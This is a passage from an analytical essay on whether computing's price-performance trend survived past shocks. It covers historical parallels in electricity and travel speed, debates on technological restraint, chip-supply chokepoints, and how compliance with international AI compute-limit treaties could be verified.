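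Even old chips have become more expensive to rent. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that customers renewing long leases on Hopper chips, a generation introduced in 2022, were paying up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). MIT FutureTech's estimate of $105 million for a training run is based on a rental price of $1.50 an hour for each Hopper chip. At $3 an hour, the run would cost $210 million.

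The shortage has probably caused a temporary dip rather than a break in the trend. Chip designs are still improving, and high prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build factories. But the shortage doesn't fully explain the flat single-precision figures. In November 2025, when graphics cards were at their cheapest, the RX 9060 XT sold for $275, so $1,000 bought 9.3 × 10^13 calculations per second, only 17% more than in 2023. Chipmakers were using their extra transistors mainly for low-precision AI arithmetic.

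The dip also shows that price-performance can fall because demand is strong. In Kurzweil's equations, more spending on computing always speeds up progress. But over a year or two, when factories are already running at capacity, more spending can raise prices instead.

### The case that the old curve still holds

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) argues that measurements like these cover too short a period. On Kurzweil's account, each technology follows its own S-shaped curve. A study that covers only the age of GPUs would find a slowdown even if the century-long trend were intact, because the next technology would not have arrived yet. The essay adds the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's old plot and finds it essentially on trend, with a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It projects roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold on a simple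 exponential.

The argument has a good precedent in the 1940s, when electronics ended the long stagnation of mechanical calculators. According to the essay, prices can also fall without any advance in engineering, since competition could reduce Nvidia's very high profit margins.

However, the result depends heavily on which machine represents the present. The RX 7600 is a cheap gaming card, and the essay uses the manufacturer's peak speed, which the chip reaches only if it carries out two instructions at once whenever it can. A complete computer, or a speed measured on real programs, would score lower. Using an AI chip's 8-bit speed instead would raise the result by another factor of five or more. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but a line that begins with general-purpose machines and ends with specialised ones will look steeper than progress on any one kind of work.

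Even with the RX 7600 as the last point, growth seems to have slowed. A former chip designer replied in the comments with a list of the cheapest computing available at different dates, in which a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, nine from 2003, and eleven from 2012. The doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, whereas double-exponential growth should have shortened it.

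The forecast is also going badly, and even Kurzweil has dropped the double exponential. A thousandfold gain in seven years would mean about a fifteenfold gain by mid-2026, but the single-precision figure fell slightly and the 8-bit figure rose by only about 40%. A new technology could still put computing back on the curve, but it would have a large gap to close.

### More computing without much cheaper computing

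The computing that goes into AI has grown far faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives these annual rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |

A developer that spends 3.5 times as much on chips that deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar gets 5.2 times the computing. This is close to the fivefold growth in the first row, although the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better price-performance for the rest.

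Spending on training AI models can't keep rising at its current rate. MIT FutureTech calculates that, if it did, the cost of training a leading model would exceed the output of the world economy by 2040. Unless AI produces extraordinary economic growth first, developers will eventually have to rely much more on cheaper hardware and better software.

Better software has already done much to lower the price of AI performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests falls five- to tenfold a year. But the cost of running the tests has stayed flat or risen, because the best models are larger and do more reasoning. AI can therefore advance very quickly while hardware gets cheaper slowly, or even gets more expensive.

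### American electricity until the 1970s

Electricity production in the United States grew much as people claim computing did, and the annual data are far better. According to the US Census Bureau's historical statistics, total production rose from 57 billion kilowatt-hours in 1920 to 1,640 billion in 1970. That is an average increase of 7% a year, or a doubling about every ten years.

| Period | Average annual growth |
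|---|---|
| 1920–1929 | 8.4% |
| 1929–1932 | −5.2% |
| 1932–1940 | 7.7% |
| 1940–1950 | 8.0% |
| 1950–1970 | 7.5% |

During the Depression, production fell by 15% in three years, and by 1940 it was still 27% below where steady growth of 7% from 1929 would have put it. By 1970 the gap had narrowed to 12%. The Second World War did little to interrupt the trend.

Growth in electricity generation then slowed to 2.4% a year between 1973 and 2007, and generation hardly grew at all over the following fourteen years, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. If it had kept growing at 7% a year after 1973, it would have increased tenfold by 2007, but it only slightly more than doubled.

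Growth in electricity use had sustained itself for decades. Rising demand let power companies build larger and more efficient plants, which made electricity cheaper, so people used more of it. The historian Richard Hirsh argues that this process was already failing in the 1960s. Power stations had stopped getting much more efficient because the metal in their boilers and turbines could not reliably withstand hotter, higher-pressure steam. In the 1970s, fuel prices, interest rates and construction costs all rose. New plants made electricity more expensive, and customers started to conserve it. The economy also grew more slowly.

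Power companies were slow to accept the change. In the mid-1970s they were still forecasting growth of about 7% a year, and they later cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors they had ordered.

A small shock may slow a trend that survived a larger one of a different kind. The recession of 1973–1975 reduced American output by about 3%, while the Depression reduced it by more than a quarter. But the recession did more lasting damage to the growth of electricity, because it came with higher costs and there were few improvements in efficiency left to offset them.

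### Top travel speed until 1969

The highest speed anyone had travelled rose even more sharply. In 1903 an experimental German electric railcar reached about 130 miles an hour. By 1939 the record was 469 miles an hour, in an aeroplane. In 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 17,500 miles an hour. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 miles an hour on their way back from the Moon.

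The doubling time of the human speed record fell from almost twenty years before 1939 to about five years afterwards, so the record would have curved upward on a logarithmic chart, as Kurzweil's line does. War helped by speeding up the development of jets and rockets. But nobody has travelled significantly faster since 1969. If the record had kept doubling every 8.7 years, its average from 1903 to 1969, it would now be about 2.3 million miles an hour.

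Part of the explanation is physics. A rocket has to carry its own fuel, and the fuel it needs rises exponentially with the speed it must gain:

launch mass ÷ final mass = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

A good chemical rocket expels its exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. To gain 11 kilometres per second, roughly Apollo's top speed, it needs a mass ratio of e^2.5, or about 12. Gaining twice as much speed takes a ratio of e^5, or about 148. Real rockets drop empty stages and must overcome gravity and air resistance, but the launch mass needed for each further doubling of speed still rises very quickly.

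The rest of the explanation is that governments stopped paying. The United States had reached the Moon first, and NASA's share of the federal budget fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster for similar reasons. Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel and few airlines wanted it. Since its retirement, passengers have flown no faster than they did around 1960.

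### How far past survival is a guide

Past survival is still evidence. For cases where we know nothing except the record, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If computing really did come through two world wars and a depression unharmed, this rule would put its chance of coming through a fourth such shock at 4/5, which is encouraging but leaves survival far from inevitable.

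The rule also assumes the next trial is like the earlier ones. The causes that ended the growth of electricity and travel speed were unlike a war. Improvements became harder to make, costs rose, and the people paying decided that further gains were not worth the price. Computing has faced milder versions of the first two problems since 2005. Chips could no longer run faster without overheating, and each doubling of transistor density has required more researchers than the last.

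We can't infer from these two examples how likely computing is to stop growing, because both were chosen because they ended. Computing also differs from them in important ways. A faster journey is worth little to most passengers if it costs several times as much, while people have so far kept finding uses for more calculation. Engineers also have more room to improve chips, which use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

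Computing also sped up again in the late 1980s, after what may have been an earlier slowdown.

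## What did believers in the trend conclude about restraint?

Believers in the trend disagreed about restraint. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, expected computing to keep improving at its usual pace until 2030, so he wanted people to give up some kinds of research. Kurzweil expected the same progress but argued that a broad ban would fail, although he supported several narrow ones. He based his case mainly on economic competition, the benefits people would lose, and the number of separate projects. Most later claims that technology is unstoppable depend even less on the chart.

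### Joy's call to give up some technologies

In 1998 Joy met Kurzweil and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. At the time Joy believed that chips would reach physical limits around 2010. He changed his mind after physicists told him that single molecules could soon serve as circuit elements. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) predicted that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day. That is twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months. He thought this much power would be enough to build the intelligent machines that Kurzweil and Moravec had described.

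Joy especially feared genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of molecules). Their products might be able to copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a tiny robot could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group could also make the new weapons, because knowledge alone might be enough, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large factories.

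Joy considered two other responses. Some people proposed defences, such as an artificial immune system of tiny machines to protect the living world, but he thought these might attack the life they were meant to protect. Others wanted to settle space, but that would not help the people left behind. The only realistic option he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

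His main precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The reasoning was that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them. International treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce than nuclear arms control. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and inspectors could detect tests by their radioactivity. Companies were developing the new technologies for commercial reasons, so forbidden work would be harder to tell from legitimate work, and a ban would be harder to verify. He expected verification to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protections for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report violations.

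The biological precedent is weaker than he made it sound. The 1972 treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The American decision is still good evidence that a government can give up a technology it is able to develop, but not that rivals will do the same.

Some of Joy's critics rejected relinquishment without sharing Kurzweil's confidence in the trend. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that faster chips aren't necessarily smarter, as the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reports. He opposed relinquishment because he thought people can't judge in advance which technologies to forgo. They still can't agree, he argued, whether cars have done more good than harm.

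### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000) took Joy's fears seriously in *Promise and Peril*. He had often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. He used exponential growth only to argue that these technologies would arrive sooner than most people expected, which makes the danger more urgent but doesn't show that a ban would fail.

He gives other reasons for opposing a broad ban. One is that people would lose the benefits of new technology. He asks whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we are cancelling new treatments because somebody might misuse the methods. Another is competition. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he writes that relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".

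Kurzweil also argues that there is no single project to stop. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from many industries making their products smaller, each for its own reasons. To end it, a government would have to interfere with electronics, medicine and materials science. If a government tried, he expects the work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would end up with most of the expertise.

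These arguments vary in strength. Competition is a serious obstacle to any country acting alone, but much less of one to an agreement that binds all the main competitors. The argument about scattered projects is convincing for nanotechnology as a whole, but less so for a technology that depends on a few expensive factories or rare materials. The underground argument depends on whether secret groups could make much progress without open research, large budgets and commercial suppliers, which varies a great deal between technologies.

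Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline that engineers not build machines able to reproduce in the natural environment. He also favoured designing tiny machines to copy themselves only after receiving a code from a secure central server. In *The Singularity Is Near* he added that targeted, temporary moratoriums might sometimes be necessary. His model was the mid-1970s pause in some genetic research, which lasted until biologists agreed on safety rules.

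He relied on defence against the remaining danger. Programmers had kept computer viruses from destroying the internet by continually developing protection against them, and he wanted governments to prepare for engineered diseases in the same way. The book mentions his proposal that the United States spend tens of billions of dollars a year on this. He thought broad bans would make such defences harder to develop, because responsible researchers would lose access to the knowledge they needed.

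Kurzweil concedes that this programme offers little protection against artificial intelligence. A secure server can't control a machine clever enough to get around it, and he writes that no purely technical strategy will work. He mainly recommends promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now, hoping that future machines will reflect the values of the society that builds them. He rejects a broad ban on advanced AI while admitting that he has no reliable alternative.

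### Stem cells and stones in a stream

Kurzweil argues most directly from past trends to the futility of policy when he discusses regulation rather than war. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on the trends he charts, although governments regulated extensively throughout. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress, and he considered one unlikely because computers and communication networks were spreading power more widely.

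Even some sympathetic readers were not persuaded that decades of regulation had made no difference. *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, described the claim as a challenge for libertarians, who generally believe that regulation slows medicine down.

Kurzweil's favourite example was stem-cell research. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. In advice to the president published by the website Edge, Kurzweil favoured reconsidering the policy and noted that far fewer lines were available than the 60 originally promised. But in his 2005 book he argued that the controversy had only sped up other approaches, such as turning skin cells directly into other cell types. California had also voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research,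 and Harvard had opened a large centre.

The next few years fitted this account well. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and a colleague in Japan turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and a year later researchers did the same with human cells. Yamanaka had wanted a method that didn't require embryos. This is still a weak test of whether bans work, because the American policy restricted only federal funding and left private and state-funded research legal. Yamanaka's method also drew on what biologists had learned from embryonic cells. People who objected to destroying embryos could reasonably see the new method as a success, since research had moved in the direction they wanted.

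*Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* quotes a stronger version of the claim, which it attributes to Kurzweil in 2020. He compares ethical debates to "stones in a stream" that the water runs around, and adds that they haven't held up any of these technologies for even one week.

His own examples contradict this. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that activists delayed golden rice, a crop genetically modified to provide vitamin A, by at least five years. He complains that new American medical technologies wait five to ten years for approval, and estimates that a million people die for each year that treatment for heart disease is delayed. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he complains that regulation slows medical innovation "at every step".

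He could answer that these delays affect particular products while the broad trends continue. The distinction is fair, but by drawing it he would concede most of his argument against Joy, who wanted to hold back particular technologies, not progress in general. If ordinary regulation can delay a useful medicine for ten years, it might also delay a dangerous technology.

Computing is an especially poor example of a trend that survived regulation. In the same testimony, Kurzweil describes the software industry as almost completely unregulated and credits this freedom for much of its success. If he is right, computing grew while governments mostly left the industry alone.

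### How much depends on the chart?

Kurzweil's 2003 testimony comes closest to connecting the claim that the trend survives slumps with the claim that restraint is futile. The House Committee on Science had called the hearing partly because of Joy's essay, although the bill it was considering was meant to support nanotechnology research, not restrict it. Kurzweil repeated his 2001 remark about repealing capitalism, then called the Great Depression a "minor blip" in the growth of the economy. A little later he said that the technologies on his charts were advancing "without losing a beat" through the slowdown after internet shares collapsed in 2000.

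But when he turns to relinquishment, he doesn't mention the Depression or the slowdown again. He repeats the arguments about benefits, competition, scattered projects and underground research, often in the same words as in 2000.

Most of Kurzweil's case would still hold if historians discovered that computing had made no progress between 1929 and 1939. A company that stopped developing AI today would still lose customers to its rivals, and patients would still miss out on new treatments. But the discovery would weaken his claim that policy has no visible effect on long-run trends, because one long stall would show that outside events can matter a great deal.

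He does use a trend to argue that nanotechnology is inevitable. In the testimony he estimates that the parts of machines are shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade, and by 2005 he had lowered this to about fourfold. In twenty years, a part 1,000 nanometres wide would shrink to 32 nanometres at the first rate and about 63 at the second. Both are under 100 nanometres, a common upper limit for nanotechnology, so his forecast doesn't depend on the exact rate. But it assumes that companies will keep making things smaller, which they do because smaller parts are often cheaper or better. The trend therefore depends on the economic argument, and mainly adds an estimate of when nanotechnology will arrive.

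In a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), Kurzweil made the same point about wars and recessions that he made in his 2007 talk. He was explaining how he could forecast the price of computing in 2010 without knowing which companies would succeed.

### Inevitability without a trend line

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a more direct argument in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used the steady improvement of hardware to estimate when machines would surpass human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. But he didn't think the trend guaranteed this outcome, because hardware might stop improving if engineers could no longer manage the complexity of their designs.

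Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He expected the work to continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

A simple example shows what this argument requires. Two countries each decide whether to develop a dangerous technology, and the numbers represent how good each outcome is for them:

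| | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A develops** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by developing the technology, and the same is true for B. Both therefore develop it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 4 points on any violator that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch more than a quarter of violators, the expected penalty is greater than the one point gained by cheating, and both countries do better by holding back.

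Vinge's argument is therefore strong against a law in one country and weaker against an agreement with effective inspections, which is why Joy gave so much attention to verification. Neither the example nor Vinge's argument depends on how computing fared in the 1930s, and we couldn't tell from even a perfectly smooth chart of computing's growth whether inspectors could catch enough violators.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made a different case in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. He noticed that several people often make the same invention independently at about the same time. More than twenty inventors had produced some kind of incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison, for example. Kelly concluded that once the necessary materials and ideas exist, somebody will make the next invention.

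He also discussed Moore's law and similar curves as signs that technology has a direction of its own. Independent invention is better evidence for his view, because it suggests why removing one inventor or laboratory may make little difference. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a worldwide restriction, because the people who invented light bulbs at the same time were all free to work on them, and they all expected to profit.

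Kelly thought people still had choices about inevitable technologies. He believed electric light was bound to appear, but that its design, its owners and the rules for using it were open. He thought bans usually only postpone a technology, and he preferred to keep testing new technologies after their release and to find better uses for harmful ones. The insecticide DDT, for example, did great damage when farmers sprayed it over cotton fields, but small amounts on the walls of houses can protect people from malaria.

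### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

If dangerous technologies are coming anyway, it may still be possible to change which ones come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival and called it differential technological development. He wanted governments and researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

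Bostrom shared some of Kurzweil's pessimism about bans. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential from ever being developed, at least in a world of many independent states with limited surveillance. How much this matters depends on how much harm one violation can do. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer can succeed even if a few factories cheat, because it still stops most of the damage. But a single violation of a ban on machines that reproduce themselves in the wild might cause a catastrophe.

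Delaying a technology is much easier than preventing it forever. Suppose that terrorists will be able to make a new kind of engineered disease in 2040, and that doctors will have a general defence against it in 2045. The world is then exposed for five years. If restrictions delay the weapon by two years and extra funding brings the defence forward by three, both arrive in 2042 and the dangerous period disappears, even though neither technology has been stopped.

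Bostrom also applied the idea to artificial intelligence. He suggested developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help control the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This only works if the superintelligence is safe, so developing it first made it more urgent to learn how to design safe AI.

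Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, concentrated on that design problem. He argued that programmers would have to get a self-improving AI right the first time, because they couldn't recall it afterwards. He later decided that this research was progressing far too slowly, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

Bostrom's proposal is compatible with Kurzweil's support for defensive technology, but it assumes that policy can do more. Kurzweil mainly wanted to speed up the defences, while Bostrom also wanted to slow down the threats. Trying to slow them down would be pointless if policy had no effect on the pace of technology.

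### Recent claims that AI is unstoppable

Kurzweil made little use of the chart when others proposed slowing AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil declined to sign. He objected that the criterion was too vague, that those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't, and that AI offered great benefits in medicine, education and energy. He had raised the last two objections before, in his response to Joy.

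Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, made one of the strongest recent claims of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation. It considers the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that only assists them an illusion, because it expects full automation to be worth so much that somebody will build it.

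The argument is closer to Kelly's and Vinge's than to Jurvetson's. Its main historical evidence is that separate inventors, and even civilisations without contact, have developed similar technologies. It makes no real use of computing's survival of wars and depressions. The conclusion suits a company whose business is automation, although that doesn't make it wrong.

Mechanize, too, compares progress to water, with humanity as a stream that follows the easiest path into a valley. The company writes that attempts to steer it "will only delay the inevitable". That still allows for delay, and ten years could matter a great deal to people who need time to make a technology safe, or whose jobs depend on the delay, even if the technology arrives in the end.

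Critics have attacked the argument from more than one side. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects complete determinism and argues that differential technological development is achievable, which revives Bostrom's idea. The title refers to the Calvinist doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded another AI company, Workshop Labs, so he also has a commercial interest in which kind of AI succeeds.

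In the other reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, keller largely agrees that technology shapes society, giving the example of rice, which needs irrigation and so encourages particular forms of social organisation. But keller objects that Mechanize offers almost no argument for its second claim, that a highly automated world will be very good by default. Even a convinced determinist therefore has reason to ask whether automation should come quickly.

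## Does surviving wars show that deliberate restraint would fail?

Even if computing improved smoothly through both world wars and the Depression, that doesn't show that deliberate restraint would fail, because none of these events was an attempt to restrain computing. The Depression cut spending on almost everything, but it didn't single out calculators. The Second World War made governments want faster calculation so badly that they paid for some of the first electronic computers. A government that wanted to slow computing would restrict something computing depends on, and it could tighten its rules when people found ways around them.

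Competition between rivals and the difficulty of catching cheats are good reasons to doubt that deliberate restraint would work, but the chart of computing's growth is not.

### Why the target matters more than the size

Suppose manufacturers can produce a million AI chips a year, and each chip needs a processor, memory and a package that joins them. A slump that cuts the supply of all three by a quarter reduces output to 750,000 chips. A policy that cuts only packaging by 90% reduces it to 100,000, even if processors and memory are plentiful.

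The policy could directly affect a much smaller share of the economy than a depression does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips spent about $53 billion on components in 2025, which is less than a two-thousandth of the world's economic output. The Depression reduced American output by more than a quarter. The indirect cost of losing the chips would be much larger than $53 billion, because data centres and many companies' share prices depend on them.

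A flood in Thailand in 2011 had a more visible effect on hard drive prices than the Depression had on Kurzweil's curve. It hit the centre of an industry that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Gwern had been tracking drive prices, which until then had halved about every year. At that rate, a 3-terabyte drive should have cost about $50 in March 2012, but it cost $200, which put progress two years behind.

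Gwern then predicted that prices would go back to halving every year from their new level, without catching up to the old trend. Even this was too optimistic, since by August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes of storage instead of the predicted 79. The flood can't explain all of the shortfall, because mergers had also left only three manufacturers, which had less reason to undercut one another. But the world economy was growing throughout, so a general slump didn't cause the slowdown.

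A policy aimed at one input will slow an industry only if the industry can't easily replace that input. In 1993 a fire at a Japanese chemical plant wiped out at least 60% of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. The price of memory for immediate delivery rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. But chipmakers identified plenty of substitutes within a week, and the long shortage that followed mostly had other causes.

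### Gwern's case that chip plants are a weak point

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argues that governments could probably delay brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. Emulation would need enormous computing power, which he says depends on the most advanced chip factories. These are few, extremely expensive and, he argues, very hard to replace.

A leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2023 the cost could reach $20 billion, including research to develop the manufacturing process, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023). Rising costs drove most companies out. Gwern cites a count of 20 manufacturers for one older generation of chips and five for the generation that was new in 2012.

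If chipmakers responded to regulation by moving to many small factories, Gwern thinks they would only help the regulators. Chips are cheap because manufacturers make them in huge numbers, so small factories would produce expensive chips and progress would slow anyway. Chip factories would also be much harder to hide than drug laboratories, because one can use 60 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and needs miles of pipes for purified water.

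He doesn't think terrorists could succeed, because factories are easy to guard against small groups, and owners could install their own power stations if somebody attacked the electricity grid. But governments can regulate factories, cut off their supplies or, in the extreme case, bomb them.

Gwern also argues that the trend's survival doesn't show it is robust, because nobody had seriously tried to slow Moore's law in the sixty years before he wrote. Governments had subsidised it, and no major war had reached the countries that made the chips. He would count it as evidence of robustness if Moore's law had survived a nuclear war, or a legal campaign like the one against file sharing.

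His main precedent is nuclear weapons. He counted only eight countries that had them 67 years after Hiroshima, though many people had once thought their spread was inevitable. Most newcomers had built fairly crude bombs, which suggests to him that governments can control the most advanced version of a technology more easily than an old one. One weakness of the comparison is that most countries have little use for a nuclear bomb in peacetime, while almost every business can use better chips.

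Gwern is much less confident that governments would act. In the late 1940s the United States knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, and it neither attacked nor issued an ultimatum. He thinks the case for slowing chips is weaker and more abstract, so he doesn't expect any military to attack chip factories to delay AI. He also thinks China would be very unlikely to join an agreement that might hurt its economic growth. Anthony Berglas once proposed outlawing faster chips but later decided that restricting hardware couldn't work.

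### How concentrated chipmaking is now

The industry has become even more concentrated since Gwern wrote. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The table combines figures from *AI Chip Components* and a related analysis by Epoch AI. The last column gives the share of 2025 world supply that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon for their AI chips.

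| Component | Who makes it | Share used for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | About 12% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, nearly all | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Over 90% |

The last column matters for policy because a limit on advanced processors would mostly affect phones, laptops and other products, while a limit on advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory would affect almost only AI. Designers could try to do without either of the latter, but their chips would be worse for training large models.

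China is trying to build its own supply chain, and lithography is its main difficulty. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a Shanghai company showed a prototype EUV light source in October with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's machines. The prototype is three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five lithography machines a year with ASML's 130 and describes a Chinese EUV prototype that had not yet made any chips. Chinese companies are doing much better in other chipmaking equipment, such as tools that etch patterns and deposit thin layers of material.

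So a few governments could probably limit the supply of advanced AI chips for some years, but their advantage won't last forever, and using it gives China a stronger reason to replace foreign equipment. The companies at these chokepoints also want to expand. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand for ASML's machines should exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers already want to place orders for 2030.

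### Could countries check on one another?

An agreement to limit AI computing would need a way to catch violators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into three tasks. Inspectors must ensure that nobody uses known chips for anything forbidden, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has a hidden stock of old ones.

They consider the first two tasks feasible with current technology. In the worst case, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site or governments can halt chip production. Finding hidden chips is harder, and it becomes much harder as the sites get smaller:

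- **10,000 H100 chips** use about 10 megawatts. They need cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres, so satellites can usually find them.
- **1,000 chips** can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket.
- **100 chips** fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one test, in which a computer program found every large data centre in satellite images and missed the four small ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

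How much this matters depends on the rule that inspectors have to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of most chips. People could keep using existing AI systems. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would take this long to reach the limit:

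10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite could therefore break the treaty in less than a week. This is why the draft prohibits groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit. But a group of 17 is far too small to see from space, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and control of new chips.

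Sales records would help a lot. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest could probably be traced too, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for this hidden stock only once, and it would gradually wear out.

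*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices that record network traffic or power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These three could start fairly soon, but the technical ones need much more research before they could withstand a government determined to cheat.

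Several weak detection methods can be useful when combined. If two independent methods each catch 15% of violators, together they catch about 28% (1 − 0.85²). In the two-country example from the earlier discussion of Vinge's argument, a 25% detection rate was enough to make cheating unprofitable. The methods may not be fully independent, though, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach its staff for interviews.

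Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI and favours a halt, so they have a stake in that conclusion. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

### Why rivals might cheat and limits might wear out

Competition, which Kurzweil and Vinge both stressed, is the best reason to expect restraint to fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

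A limit on computing would also become less effective over time. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. After a little over four years, someone could train it with 10^24 operations, within the draft treaty's limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. Hardware is also getting cheaper. If the computing that a fixed budget buys keeps growing at the recent rate of 49% a year, a secret project could buy seven times as much after five years for the same money. New methods may also let people train models on ordinary graphics cards scattered among many buildings, a possibility that Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

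Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well. If these restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to 30% a year, the limit would last more than seventeen years instead of four. But a research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a factory. It would also interfere much more with scientific freedom.

This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on the chart. To judge it, we need to know how fast algorithms are improving, how small a dangerous project can be, and how long ASML and TSMC will stay ahead. The price of computing also matters, because the faster it falls, the sooner a limit stops working. But the relevant rate is today's, not that of the 1930s.

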